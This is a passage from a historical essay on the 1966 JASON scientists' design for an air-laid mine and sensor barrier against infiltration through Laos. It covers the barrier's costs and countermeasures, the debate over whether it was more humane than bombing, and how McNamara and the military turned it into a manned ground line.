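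Aircraft would first close the paths that nobody was using yet. They would scatter Gravel mines, very small mines meant to injure people on foot, over about twenty valleys and their slopes. These minefields would be about two and a half kilometres deep, compared with 100 to 200 metres for conventional ones. The aircraft would also drop "button bomblets", charges the size of an aspirin that made a loud noise when someone stepped on them but did not injure a person wearing shoes.

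The designers judged the minefield by the chance that somebody could cross it without treading on a mine. If mines lie at random and a person crossing would tread on N of them on average, the chance of missing them all is e^−N, where e is about 2.718. When N is three, the chance is about 5 per cent. The designers estimated roughly this chance of crossing without setting off a button bomblet, and a similar chance for the mines. The figure is plausible, because a man walking two and a half kilometres takes about 3,500 steps and his soles touch about 70 square metres of ground. With one mine for every 20 square metres, he would tread on three or four.

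The calculation assumes that the enemy cannot see the mines or sweep them aside. The designers relied on sensors and bombs for the two trails already in use because they assumed the enemy could see or clear mines there.

The sensor was an adapted sonobuoy, a device that navy aircraft dropped into the sea to detect submarines. The navy was testing a version with an ordinary microphone instead of an underwater one and a parachute that would catch in the treetops. It could pick up a truck about 2,000 feet away. The designers did not count on it to pick up footsteps, so they added the button bomblets, which they thought the sensor could detect at about 200 feet. Noise switched on the sensor's radio transmitter, and an aircraft could receive the signal from 25 to 30 miles away.

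Along each trail, aircraft would drop about a hundred sensors over a stretch 20 kilometres long and one kilometre wide. If a platoon of forty to fifty men walked into it, some would step on bomblets, and the nearest sensors would transmit. Crews in patrol aircraft would monitor the signals day and night, ignoring single bangs and looking for a pattern that showed where the platoon was to within about half a square kilometre. The crew on duty would then drop Gravel mines to pin the men down, call in a strike aircraft and mark the place with smoke or a flare. The strike pilot would probably not be able to see anyone under the trees, so he would cover the whole half square kilometre with cluster bombs, which opened in the air and scattered small bomblets over a circle about 800 feet across. Afterwards, aircraft would mine the area again.

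The designers aimed to kill about 30% of the men in each group they struck. They assumed that 7,000 men would come through each month, or about six platoons a day.

### The zone against trucks

The zone against trucks would cover about 100 by 40 kilometres of Laos, where the terrain forced the roads close together. It would work in much the same way but without the button bomblets, since trucks make enough noise for the sensors to detect. Aircraft would drop a sensor about every mile beside every road that trucks could use. Four patrol aircraft would stay in the air around the clock, each covering about 130 kilometres of main road. When sensors picked up a convoy, the crew could locate it to within a kilometre and send a strike aircraft there.

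At dusk the patrol aircraft would also scatter Gravel along parts of the roads, to slow the convoys and make it dangerous for drivers to leave their trucks. These mines would stop working after a day, so that friendly teams could still go in on foot to watch the roads or plant larger mines. The United States could not use such teams on a large scale, because it wanted to be able to deny its operations in Laos. It hoped that the Soviet Union would then keep ignoring these operations and that some of the 1962 Geneva Agreements on Laos would survive. The designers admitted that the barrier itself would be hard to deny.

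Reconnaissance aircraft would photograph the whole area at least once a week so that photo interpreters could look for new roads or signs that porters were replacing trucks. The designers thought that finding enough good interpreters might be one of the hardest parts of the plan.

### What it would take each month

The two zones needed roughly the following. The last column gives the rounded totals in the designers' summary, which are somewhat higher than the sums of the detailed estimates.

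| | Against people on foot | Against trucks | Total in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel mines per month | 13 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| Button bomblets per month | 25 million | none | possibly 25 million |
| Cluster bombs per month | 3,250 | 6,500 | 10,000 |
| Sensors per month | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Strike sorties per month | 180 | 270 | 500 |
| Patrol aircraft | 34 | 34 | 68 |
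| Cost per year | $340 million | $400 million | about $800 million |

The sensor figure is high because the batteries lasted only two weeks. With 400 sensors in each of the two zones, aircraft would have to replace all 800 twice a month.

The mined part of the foot zone was equivalent to a strip 100 kilometres long and five wide, or 500 square kilometres. If all 20 million Gravel mines fell evenly on it, there would be one for every 25 square metres each month. The designers planned a slightly denser field, with 13 million mines sown over half the strip, or one for every 19 square metres. Aircraft would renew the field every month, on the untested assumption that most of the mines would last that long in the damp.

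At two tons per truck, 180 tons a day came to 90 truckloads, or nine convoys of ten trucks. The plan allowed about 17 strike sorties a day: nine for the convoys, six for the platoons and two to spare. This was very few by the standards of the air war. By October 1966 American aircraft were flying 12,000 attack sorties a month over North Vietnam, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*. The designers thought so few would be enough because each cluster bomb covered a wide area. They estimated that ordinary 750-pound bombs would take about 200 times as many bombs and sorties to do the same job against trucks.

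The strikes would still have let most of the supplies through. If they destroyed three trucks in ten, 27 trucks a day would be lost with 54 tons of cargo, and 126 tons would arrive. Elsewhere in their report, the designers considered that the large enemy units might need as little as 10 tons a day. Losing the trucks would have hurt more than losing the cargo, since 27 a day is about 800 a month, more than were operating in Laos at any one time. But Hanoi could import more trucks, and the designers were relying on "the presumption that the enemy will not continue" to use the route despite such losses. The scientists had criticised similar reasoning behind the bombing. The barrier's designers were assuming less, since Hanoi had only to give up a supply route and not the war, but they had no better way to predict what it would do.

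The quantities also depended on the traffic. In the summary, 180 tons a day is an upper limit, but it is only about the middle of the range in the detailed calculation. At 300 tons a day, the zone against trucks would need 450 strike sorties a month instead of 270.

Most of the $800 million would go on mines and cluster bombs, which cost about $4,000 each. The total excluded the cost of new factories, development, aircraft and aircraft losses. New factories would be needed because manufacturers were making fewer than 1,000 of these cluster bombs a month, a tenth of what the barrier required. Gravel production was limited by the supply of its explosive, lead azide, and nobody had yet built a dispenser for the button bomblets. It was also uncertain whether the mines would reach the ground through the jungle canopy. The designers had heard of one test in Panama but doubted that its results were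 convincing on their own.

### The "battle of the barrier"

The designers assumed that the North Vietnamese would find ways to counter the barrier, and listed many. Soldiers could walk singly instead of in platoons, dig foxholes along the trails, or lay sections of bamboo bridge over the mines. They could send porters ahead to clear the way, though this might make porters harder to recruit. They could fire mortars into the minefield to set off false alarms until the Americans ran out of strikes.

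Truck drivers could counter the barrier by no longer travelling in convoys. If the 90 trucks drove one at a time and each drew its own strike, the barrier would need 90 strikes a day against trucks instead of nine. The North Vietnamese could also run truck engines near the sensors to jam them, or abandon trucks and carry everything on foot and by bicycle. The designers had little doubt that the North Vietnamese could do this if necessary. They worried most that the North Vietnamese would move many more anti-aircraft guns into the area and use false signals to lure American aircraft towards the guns. The designers wrote that this problem needed "much more thought".

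The JASON scientists did not expect any single version of the barrier to last. They wrote that they were pitting "a technical system against highly determined and ingenious human beings on the ground". They thought the North Vietnamese might learn to cope with the first version within a few months, and that the Americans would then have to add new mines and sensors to pose new problems. They called this contest a dynamic "battle of the barrier". The next improvements would include tripwire mines, mines that could destroy vehicles, sensors that detected vibrations in the ground, and computers on the ground to separate real signals from false ones. They advised that the first version was not worth installing without such a programme.

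The timetable was a weakness in this plan. The first version would take about a year, but the designers did not expect the much better weapons and sensors until 18 months to two years after the start. If the North Vietnamese needed only a few months to adapt, they might defeat the first version before its replacement was ready. The designers therefore stressed surprise, and wanted to prepare all the equipment before laying the whole barrier within two weeks. If the Americans used Gravel in small amounts beforehand, the North Vietnamese would already know how to deal with it.

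Even a barrier that nobody could cross would leave other routes. The navy was patrolling the coast of South Vietnam, but it did not search every boat, and the designers doubted that these patrols could stop smugglers from landing about a hundred men a day from the fishing fleet. If the large enemy units needed only 10 tons of supplies a day, one ship a month could bring them. Supplies could also go through Cambodia or down the Mekong by night. Or the North Vietnamese army could drive the Laotian government's troops out of the plain to the west and open new roads there, which would spread the fighting that the barrier was meant to reduce.

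### Measuring success

The designers warned that it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working. They estimated that about 100,000 enemy troops were in the South and about 5,000 more arrived each month. At that rate it took 20 months to replace the whole force, so even if infiltration stopped completely, the troops already there could fight on for months with stored supplies. The Americans might give up on a working barrier because they saw no result, or they might not notice the North Vietnamese gradually shifting to another route until that route was well established.

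The designers wanted to start collecting better information before the barrier went in, so that they could compare later figures with it. Trucks were fairly easy to count, but estimates of the number of men came from observers on the ground who saw only a small part of the traffic and whose reports were unreliable. The designers also wanted many more patrols south of the minefield and a closer watch on the other routes. The bombing study had raised a similar problem with Rolling Thunder.

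### Who should run it, and what it should replace

The parts of the barrier would have to come from all the armed services. The designers doubted that organisations working separately would give the project the same priority or meet the same deadlines, so they asked for "central direction of a tri-Service effort". They proposed a task force to produce a detailed design, test the equipment and speed up the development of new mines. If the prospects still looked good after a few months, the task force would help the operating forces install the barrier.

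The scientists did not say whether Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam already under way, should continue. They wrote that the barrier "would not necessarily replace current efforts" against infiltration and would most likely add to them. Yet the Pentagon's historians, who had all four of the summer's reports, describe the barrier as the scientists' alternative to the bombing, and Deitchman later remembered it as a way to ease the pressure to bomb the North. The scientists may well have wanted the barrier to replace the bombing, but its technical design did not depend on that.

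### The odds

On 6 September McNamara flew to Zacharias's house on Cape Cod to discuss the design with some of the scientists. Deitchman, who flew up with him, recalled that they talked at length about countermeasures. McNamara then indicated that he liked the idea enough to risk it, although the scientists had told him it had "about a one in twenty chance of success".

The one-in-twenty figure comes only from Deitchman's memory, and the written design does not estimate the chance of success. He did not explain what he meant by success. One in twenty seems far too low if he meant making the journey south harder, because the designers thought that over the years their system could make it very much harder for the North to keep building up its forces. The estimate is easier to believe if he meant cutting the flow below what the enemy needed and keeping it there through years of countermeasures.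 McNamara was more hopeful in October, when he told the President that the barrier might not be fully effective at first but that he believed it could be made so in time.

McNamara's figures suggest why he might have accepted poor odds. In the same October memo, which *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* reproduces in part, he estimated that each additional thousand sorties would cost $20 million and lose four men and aircraft, and judged that even 5,000 more a month would probably have no significant effect on the war. At $20 million per thousand, 12,000 sorties a month cost $240 million. The barrier's estimated running cost for a year, excluding aircraft and their losses, equaled between three and four months of bombing at that level.

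## Was the barrier meant to be less brutal than bombing?

Writers have often presented the barrier as a humane alternative to bombing North Vietnam. Ienna and Turchetti trace this view to an October 1972 article in *Physics Today*, in which the journalist Gloria Lubkin gave JASON a humanizing role in the war. By then protesters in Europe were calling Jasons war criminals, so people who had worked on the barrier had good reason to present it as humane. But private letters and memos from 1966 to 1968 show that several of them already hoped it would help to wind down the war.

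### What the scientists said at the time

Fisher proposed a barrier in January 1966 so that the bombing could stop, and that April Zacharias wrote to Gell-Mann of his hopes for a political settlement. Rathjens doubted that he should be working for the Pentagon at all. He told Kistiakowsky the same month that the United States was "most clearly in error" on the political and moral side of the war, where he felt least able to help. These statements show why people wanted a study, but they all date from before the scientists had designed anything.

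The fullest early statement about the barrier itself is a memo Kistiakowsky wrote in July 1967, which Bridger found in his papers. Kistiakowsky, who was then advising the Pentagon on how to build the barrier, called it "a tool for de-escalation" and thought Hanoi could use it as an excuse to send fewer men south without seeming to give in to the bombing. He wanted the United States to cut the bombing sharply at the same time and tell Hanoi that it would treat any increase in infiltration as an escalation. Early tests had gone only moderately well, but he did not want a bombing halt to wait for better results. He wrote that somebody would have to claim that the barrier worked "without really knowing that this is so". To help de-escalate the war, the barrier did not need to kill many people, or even work well, as long as both governments acted as if it worked.

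Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who advised Johnson and had a small part in the summer study, hoped that the barrier would let an international police force replace American troops. In a June 1967 memo, he wrote that he thought a bluff would fail because nobody would believe in the barrier unless it worked. He also wanted to get the war "off the President's back" before Johnson's next term.

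Fredrik Zachariasen, one of the barrier's designers, wrote to Kistiakowsky in June 1968 that "all of us had originally hoped" it would be part of a general de-escalation. He was looking back after two years, but General Westmoreland had already recorded his suspicion in November 1966 that "certain parties" wanted a barrier so that the bombing of the North could stop. Westmoreland thought this completely unrealistic.

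Robert Ginsburgh, an assistant to the Joint Chiefs who worked on the White House security staff, believed such hopes had affected the scientists' judgement. He told Rostow that they would have been much less enthusiastic about the barrier if they had examined it as rigorously as the bombing. He had a point, because their figures for how many people and trucks the barrier would hit left out all countermeasures, though they did list these separately.

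At least one designer was also interested in less deadly weapons. In August 1966, the month of the barrier report, Leon Lederman joined Kenneth Case and Malvin Ruderman in proposing tiny darts tipped with an anaesthetic. Scattered by a gun or bomb, the darts would put everyone in an area to sleep for 4 to 20 hours. The three scientists were thinking of fighting in places where villagers were present, and hoped for "a more humane way of waging war". The following spring Lederman and Val Fitch proposed a new mine for the barrier. It was shaped like a pencil, with fins, and would bury itself in a trail, leaving a plunger just above the surface for someone to step on.

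### What they said later

Goldberger explained his thinking to some antiwar scientists in Berkeley, and *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972) included a summary after he had commented on a draft. He had seen the barrier as a substitute for the air war, one that would drastically reduce civilian casualties. If it worked, he thought, American ground troops might leave or pull back to enclaves around the towns, and the fighting might shrink until the *New York Times* reported it only on page 34. This is the clearest statement that the barrier was supposed to spare civilians, but it dates from six years after the design. In 1966 and 1967 the scientists wrote mainly about shrinking or ending the war.

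Freeman Dyson refused to work on the barrier. In a 1979 memoir, which Bridger quotes, he wrote that it was morally better to defend a fixed frontier than to "ravage and batter a whole country". But he thought that the war was wrong from the beginning and that a defensive strategy would not make it right. Some of his friends had worked on the barrier because they believed it would save many lives, and he did not condemn them.

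Not all Jasons wanted to wind down the war. Steven Weinberg later recalled that some treated it as a purely military problem on which they could give useful advice, while others thought it was a nasty business that would end soonest if the United States won. He did not say how many from each group worked on the barrier.

### Fewer flights over emptier country

The design gives some support to the view that the barrier was meant to be less brutal than bombing. Deitchman and his colleagues hoped for less fighting in the highlands, and thought a smaller war would also be less likely to escalate or draw in other countries.

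The designers put the barrier where few people lived. They estimated at most about 20 people per square mile, almost all from the hill peoples known as Montagnards, and noted that many villages were now empty. Ienna and Turchetti describe the country around the Trail as densely populated, but they place it in Vietnam, and the designers had consulted people who had studied the region. Still, the zone against people on foot covered about 770 square miles, so as many as 15,000 people could have lived there. The designers said they preferred such country to "avoid antagonizing sizable populations", which is an argument about goodwill, though the choice would also have saved lives.

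The barrier looks far milder than the bombing when measured by flights, but less so when measured by bomb weight. It called for 500 strike sorties a month, about a twenty-fourth of the roughly 12,000 attack sorties over North Vietnam. Its 10,000 cluster bombs a month, at 750 pounds each, would have weighed 3,750 tons. That is about a fifth of the nearly 19,000 tons a month that American aircraft dropped on North Vietnam in 1967, based on the annual total of 226,000 tons that Bridger takes from Gaddis. The two fractions differ because each strike aircraft would have carried an unusually heavy load.

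The weight of bombs is also a poor guide to deaths. Pilots over North Vietnam aimed many of their bombs at bridges, roads and fuel tanks, while cluster bombs covered a far wider area. The barrier's designers did not estimate how many civilians it would kill, so McNamara could not directly compare its civilian death toll with that of the bombing.

The comparison also depends on the barrier replacing the bombing of the North. Most of the barrier would lie in Laos, where American aircraft were already attacking the Trail, and the designers expected its strikes to add to those attacks. So the barrier probably meant more bombing for people living near the Trail, whatever happened in North Vietnam.

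### What the weapons did to people

The Gravel mine was a small cloth packet of explosive. Paul Dickson, a historian of the electronic battlefield whom Bridger quotes, wrote that it looked like a piece of ravioli and was meant "to blow off the foot that steps on it". The designers hoped later versions might also throw fragments, so the existing mine presumably did its damage by blast. The rest camps along the trails had only three to ten staff, sometimes including a nurse.

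Each cluster bomb held about 600 bomblets filled with steel pellets. When a bomblet burst, the pellets flew out fast enough to go deep into the body, and several could hit a person close by. Ienna and Turchetti report that physicists who examined such weapons for the Russell Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry into American war crimes, found that the weapons could not destroy concrete or steel and were mainly useful for killing people. That description does not fully fit the barrier, because its designers also expected the bomblets to destroy trucks and planned to use two-thirds of the cluster bombs against them. These attacks would still have endangered the drivers, and the designers assumed that the strike pilots would not be able to see individual trucks.

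Ten thousand cluster bombs a month would scatter about six million bomblets, or 72 million a year. A strike on one platoon of forty or fifty men would use about 18 cluster bombs, which would spread nearly 11,000 bomblets over half a square kilometre, or one for every 46 square metres. If the strikes killed as many men as the designers planned, about 2,100 would die each month.

Richard Garwin, a Jason who went to Vietnam in 1968 to help put the sensors to use, said in a 1991 interview that the aim was to stop people from coming at all. He compared the barrier to a perfect minefield, which nobody would bother to enter, "so you don't hurt anybody". This fairly describes successful deterrence, but a great many people could have died before it worked, because the North Vietnamese would first have to learn that they could not get through. Deitchman and colleagues expected them to begin by trying,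 and thought Hanoi would probably turn to negotiation only after its other options had failed.

The mines could also have gone on hurting people after the traffic stopped. Only the mines on the roads would disarm themselves, not the 13 million Gravel mines to be sown each month against people on foot. The designers suggested giving the Gravel mines a plastic liner if damp ruined them too soon. If the factories could not make enough mines, the designers were prepared to use longer-lived ones and sow them less often. Damp would presumably have ruined most of the mines eventually, so the minefield was not meant to be permanent. But the mines would be hard to see, and the designers made no plan for clearing the ground.

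### The porters

Many of the people on the Trail were not soldiers. Perhaps 10,000 of the 60,000 who may have kept the supply system running belonged to the North Vietnamese army. Local porters, most of them Montagnards, also carried supplies in groups of about ten, with about 100 pounds on their backs or 500 pounds on a bicycle. Deitchman and colleagues wrote that porters in southern Laos were "hired or impressed", meaning that some were forced to work. The scientists had heard that the porters sang and shouted as they walked, and took this as a sign that the porters did not fear attack.

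The designers intended the barrier to work against porters as well as troops. The sensors would pick up the bang of a button bomblet whoever stepped on it. The designers expected many porters to flee the area if the North Vietnamese sent them ahead to clear the mines, but did not discuss what would happen to porters who could not flee.

Brown and colleagues complained that the Jasons had opposed the bombing because it was not working, not because it was "better for Vietnamese to live than to die". This fairly describes the written argument but is less convincing as a judgement of the scientists, because advisers who wanted the Pentagon to listen had a reason to leave morality out, as Weinberg and his colleagues deliberately did in their nuclear study. But the barrier's designers also set no rule for sparing porters or villages, and people using their plan could not be expected to infer one.

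### Was a bombing halt a condition?

The design did not make the barrier conditional on a bombing halt. Deitchman and colleagues made four recommendations, which covered intelligence about the Trail, a task force, new mines and sensors, and ways to check the results, but none concerned the bombing of North Vietnam. They said the barrier would most likely be added to existing efforts against infiltration and supply, and elsewhere they described the bombing of the North as partly an effort to cut supplies. They also wrote that if the barrier succeeded, Washington might press Hanoi to negotiate, apply "heavily increased military pressure" in the highlands, or do both.

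Ienna and Turchetti report that Goldberger later blamed the military for making the barrier an "add on, and not a substitute". He may well have wanted a substitute for bombing, but the report with his name on the title page did not recommend one.

The summer study as a whole seems to have gone further than the barrier report. In a June 1968 note quoted by Bridger, Kistiakowsky wrote that the study had concluded that the barrier "could and should be used" to de-escalate the war, and specifically to make the bombing of the North unnecessary. Donald Glaser, a physicist who had worked on the bombing study, told the Berkeley scientists in 1972 that it had recommended halting the bombing. He had come to think the whole affair was "a con job", because the government had used the scientists' technical work without listening to them.

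Both men were describing recommendations, and neither claimed that the scientists had offered the barrier only if the bombing stopped. The Pentagon's historians called the barrier "a real alternative to further escalation" of the air war, which could simply mean that the bombing would not get heavier. Brown and colleagues reprinted what the historians called the central part of the scientists' recommendation, which is about where to put the barrier and what equipment to use.

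Kistiakowsky did set a condition, but only for his own help. When McNamara wanted him as an adviser on building the barrier in the autumn of 1966, Kistiakowsky telephoned to say that he opposed the government's Vietnam policy and would take the job only if McNamara agreed that the barrier should make the bombing unnecessary. McNamara assured him that if the barrier succeeded, he would try to use it to end the bombing. Kistiakowsky then accepted and invited other Jasons to join him. He wrote this account after resigning, when he had reason to stress the promise, but it fits his 1967 memo. The fact that he asked for the promise suggests that the written reports had not made a bombing halt a condition.

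The Jasons wrote a second barrier study in the summer of 1967, a year after they had handed over the design. By Kistiakowsky's account, they argued that the barrier could work politically only if the United States stopped bombing the North very soon after putting it into operation. The Pentagon was already testing parts of the barrier by then.

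## How did McNamara and the military change the plan?

McNamara acted on the barrier before he had finished questioning the scientists about it. They briefed him and McNaughton in Washington on 30 August 1966, and he flew to Cape Cod on 6 September to go through the design with them again. On 3 September, between the two meetings, he wrote about the barrier to General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and enclosed six pages of the scientists' report. He was "inclined to believe that the proposal has sufficient merit" for the Pentagon to accept it in principle, perhaps with changes. The quotation comes from the notes to a reply that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966) sent two weeks later. According to the same notes, Wheeler had advised against a barrier in April and had sent McNamara a feasibility study to support this advice.

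Wheeler was milder in September. According to *The Air War in North Vietnam*, he reported that the Chiefs agreed that one manager, Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, should run the project from the Pentagon's research directorate. The Chiefs worried mainly about money, because they expected the services would have to fund the barrier from their existing programmes.

Admiral Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, sent a much harsher reply on 13 September. He doubted that the barrier "would impede infiltration, even initially", and thought it would use enormous amounts of time, labour and material. Its troops and aircraft would have to come either from the United States or from work he considered more important, namely the air operations already under way and pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under Saigon's control. The men holding the barrier would have to stay in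 place, and a mobile enemy could attack them from both north and south.

The Pentagon's historians called this little more than a rehash of what Sharp had written in April. That is partly fair, because Sharp was still counting the engineers, ports and roads that a ground barrier would need, although the scientists had designed a barrier that relied on aircraft. But a month later McNamara was recommending a barrier much closer to the one Sharp had in mind. Sharp also had a rival plan to protect, a strategy for the war that he had just drafted with General Westmoreland, the commander in South Vietnam. It relied on "unremitting but selective" air and naval attacks on the North.

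McNamara went ahead anyway, and on 15 September he appointed Starbird to head a new organisation, Joint Task Force 728, which later took the cover name Defense Communications Planning Group. Starbird already ran the Defense Communications Agency, so the name would not have attracted much attention. The appointment largely met the scientists' request for one office to direct the work of all the services.

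They had also advised spending a few months on design and testing before anyone decided to install the barrier. McNamara did not authorise commanders to use the resources for the ground line until June 1967, and until then he described the work as preparation. Brush (1996) therefore overstates the case in *The Story Behind the McNamara Line* by writing that McNamara approved the barrier without these further studies. But McNamara's staff were testing equipment, ordering material and planning deployments all at once, against a fixed deadline of 1 November 1967, which in practice made it hard for the tests to change the decision.

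### From substitute to addition

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their formal view on 17 September. They thought the barrier might shorten the war, and they accepted Starbird's appointment, though they considered his deadline optimistic. They noted and agreed that the barrier, as McNamara had described it on 3 September, was "not offered as a substitute" for any major US or allied operation in North or South Vietnam. They also wanted the barrier to have enough separate supplies that it would not take critical munitions or strike aircraft from other operations.

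If the Chiefs read his memo correctly, McNamara himself presented the barrier as an addition four days after the scientists briefed him, before any officer had replied. The scientists' report did not rule this out. It is unclear whether he raised the matter with them on Cape Cod.

McNamara still seems to have seen the barrier as a possible substitute for Rolling Thunder. Cosmas (2009) says so in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and The War in Vietnam, 1960–1968*, the Chiefs' official history, and McNamara's promise to Kistiakowsky that autumn suggests the same. He could have been sincere with both Kistiakowsky and the Chiefs. If the barrier worked, he could later use it to argue for a bombing halt, and in the meantime he could truthfully tell the Chiefs that he was not asking them to give anything up.

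McNamara went to Vietnam on 10 October and put the barrier first on the agenda for his talks there. Four days later, in his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he recommended five steps: hold American forces at 470,000 men, install a barrier, level off the bombing of the North, revive pacification, and press for negotiations. He argued for the barrier and the levelling-off separately. He wanted to level off the bombing because extra sorties no longer achieved much, which would have been true with or without a barrier.

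He also suggested that Johnson consider stopping the bombing of the North, or moving it away from Hanoi and Haiphong to the infiltration routes. He tied this to starting peace talks, not to progress on the barrier. Until talks began, he wrote, the bombing would keep pressure on Hanoi and remain useful for bargaining. The barrier was therefore an alternative to heavier bombing, and the existing bombing would continue alongside it.

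The Chiefs dissented the same day and asked McNamara to show their memo to the President. They opposed any limit on the bombing, which they called one of the President's "two trump cards", along with the American troops in the South. They wrote that he should not give it up unless North Vietnam ended its aggression. They wanted to attack the steel plant, the power stations, the Hanoi rail yards and parts of the ports. They endorsed the barrier in principle, repeating only their concern about diverted resources.

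In October McNamara's analysts argued that the extra sorties Sharp wanted would lose 230 aircraft in 1967, at a cost of $1.1 billion, and do negligible damage to North Vietnam. The Chiefs suspected that this argument was meant to justify taking money from the bombing to pay for the barrier. On 4 November they replied that nobody had analysed the barrier's costs, which could well exceed $1.1 billion, and that its effectiveness was "open to serious question". They were right that the costs had not been analysed. The scientists had only roughly estimated them at $800 million a year, and McNamara was already using a figure of $1 billion. Brush adds $1.6 billion for research and development and $600 million for a command centre in Thailand.

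Johnson waited until after the congressional elections and then sided with McNamara on the bombing. On 11 November McNamara told the Chiefs that they would not get the extra sorties over the North. Six days later, in a draft budget memo, his department again favoured the barrier over heavier bombing, but it argued for limiting the bombing rather than ending it. The department wrote, "A substantial air interdiction campaign is clearly necessary and worthwhile." It reasoned that bombing forced trucks to travel at night and kept repair crews busy, but that a much smaller campaign would have done this almost as well.

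On 12 December McNamara telephoned Johnson to say that he was sending Starbird to work out plans with Westmoreland. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the call, he said the military leaders opposed the barrier, with the possible exception of Westmoreland and Wheeler. They objected to static defence on principle, and compared the barrier to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. Some also feared that a barrier might weaken the arguments for bombing the North. McNamara said that since he and his colleagues had no winning plan to offer, "we need to buy a little insurance". He did not want to order the barrier "over the objection of all the military leaders", but he wanted to prepare it so that Johnson could choose to install it later, and Johnson said "OK".

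McNamara probably offered the barrier as an addition to the bombing partly because he needed some officers on his side. He had the authority to order a barrier, but they would have to build and operate it. Westmoreland was the most important of them, and he was wavering. McNaughton had talked to him at a conference in Manila in late October and found that he "seems to be fighting the barrier less", although he obviously feared that its main purpose was to justify stopping the bombing, at which he "shudders". Westmoreland had even begun to suggest improvements, such as a battalion of Nike anti-aircraft missiles to fire at targets on the ground. Offering the barrier as an addition helped to keep him from opposing it. It also meant that the barrier could replace the bombing only if it worked and somebody with McNamara's authority then argued that the bombing was unnecessary.

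### A barrier with soldiers in it

McNamara's October memo also changed the design. The scientists had treated a manned fence near the coast as optional. McNamara proposed fences, wire, sensors, artillery, aircraft and mobile troops for the whole eastern part, and air-laid mines and sensors mainly for Laos. He wanted to assign 10,000 to 20,000 men to build and maintain the barrier. Brush attributes a troop-manned barrier along the southern side of the DMZ to JASON, but that was the plan after McNamara and the military had changed it.

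It is not certain who persuaded McNamara to make the ground barrier a central part of the plan. Starbird had toured Vietnam early in October and stayed for the first day of McNamara's visit, so the suggestion may have come from him or from the commanders he met. It could also have come from McNaughton's memo that spring, which proposed walls, ditches and strongpoints. The Pentagon's historians do not mention the scientists taking any part in the decisions after 6 September.

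There was a reasonable argument for using soldiers. George Carver, a CIA official who commented on McNamara's memo, thought air attacks in Laos would not effectively check infiltration without action on the ground as well. The scientists' scheme also went to commanders who already had their own ideas about how to block the routes with soldiers. According to Brush, the head of the American advisory group in Saigon proposed a cordon along the Laotian border to McNamara in 1961. In 1964 Westmoreland suggested that engineers build a road from South Vietnam across Laos to Thailand, and that the international force protecting them serve as the barrier.

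Starbird's group finished defining the project on 22 December. Cosmas reports that in January 1967 the Joint Chiefs asked the commanders in the field for two plans based on its work, one for a conventional ground barrier in the eastern part of Quang Tri, South Vietnam's northernmost province, and one for an air-supported barrier running west into Laos. The scientists had designed a single system with a possible fence at one end, but the fence now had a separate plan with an earlier due date.

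Westmoreland sent in the ground plan on 26 January, drawing on a draft by the Marines, who would have to build and man the line. The line would run about 19 miles inland from the coast, just south of the DMZ. Barbed wire and minefields, fitted with sensors and searchlights, would block the known routes and push intruders towards strongpoints. A reinforced company would hold each strongpoint from bunkers and trenches around a helicopter pad. Larger bases to the rear would have artillery that could reach the strongpoints. Westmoreland wanted 7,691 additional men to start with, and eventually a division, an armoured cavalry regiment and their supporting units.

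McNamara set a lower aim than the scientists had. He said the line would make infiltration harder and more costly but would not stop it, and he asked the Pentagon to drop the word "barrier" because it suggested an impenetrable defence.

Kistiakowsky and several Jasons were still advising on the project, so they had some say over equipment and could tell officials what they thought the barrier was for. But Cosmas mentions no scientist in the exchanges that settled where the ground line would go, how many troops it would need and when construction would begin.

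### The officers' case

The Marines disliked the ground line from the start because it would tie them to fixed positions, and they preferred to move around and attack. In December 1966 their commander in Vietnam, Lieutenant General Lewis Walt, said that if he had the additional troops the plan called for, he could do "a far better job of sealing the DMZ" without the barrier. Sharp advised against keeping to the deadline, because building and manning the line would take troops who were already in Vietnam or on their way there.

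The heads of the four services recommended against the whole plan. Besides requiring the additional men, it would divert about 11,500 American and South Vietnamese soldiers from other work. The Saigon government would have to provide some 23,000 acres and move between 13,000 and 18,000 civilians. They also pointed out that there had been very little infiltration in the north-eastern corner of the country, where the line would go. This objection was strong because the line, unlike the scientists' barrier, would start in a populated area that few infiltrators used.

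Wheeler disagreed with his colleagues, arguing that the coastal plain could become an infiltration route and that enemy activity near the DMZ might draw in large numbers of troops with or without a line. He added that plans could change if necessary. McNamara took his advice and ordered preparations to go forward quickly. To find the troops without calling up reserves, the Chiefs proposed taking 8,353 men from army divisions that the United States had set aside to reinforce NATO. The army and navy wanted another $296 million to equip these men and make up for their transfer. On 8 April McNamara approved most of the request for planning purposes, allowing 7,522 more men in South Vietnam and 300 at sea.

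The number of troops required mattered because Westmoreland was already short of them. In March he had asked for about 80,000 more men, which he described as the minimum he needed. He did not have enough troops to hold newly cleared areas, and the Marines were fighting off repeated attacks near the DMZ.

In May 1967 Marine and South Vietnamese battalions entered the southern half of the DMZ to destroy North Vietnamese positions and remove some 10,000 civilians, partly to make way for the barrier. Over eleven days, 163 of the allied troops died and 1,012 were wounded. The operations also had other purposes, so only some of these losses can be attributed to the barrier.

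A comparison with Algeria helps show where the officers' case was strongest. In 1957 the French army completed the Morice Line along Algeria's borders with Tunisia and Morocco, with an electric fence, mines, radar and patrols. Brush reports that it cut infiltration by as much as 90 per cent. Its 80,000 troops held about 1,200 kilometres, or roughly 66 men per kilometre. Westmoreland's first 7,691 men would have held about 30 kilometres, with more than 250 men per kilometre. Static defence could therefore work, and the American line would have been well manned by comparison. But the Algerian guerrillas could not easily go around the French line, and they had no army with heavy artillery behind them. The North Vietnamese could go through Laos, and much of the American line would lie within range of their guns just north of the DMZ.

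The officers had a good case against the ground line, but a weaker one against the scientists' original design, which needed few soldiers on the ground. The officers also decided some of the details themselves. McNamara had asked for fences, wire and mobile troops, and Westmoreland's headquarters and the Marines turned this into strongpoints within range of enemy fire.

### The minefield that stayed a test

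Westmoreland's staff finished the plan for the air-supported barrier in March 1967. They intended the part against trucks to start working by 1 November, when the part against people on foot would only be starting a trial. Cosmas explains that the staff thought stopping men on foot from the air would be far harder, perhaps impossible, and that the attempt would take massive quantities of sensors and bombs. Many of the components still needed testing or had not gone into production.

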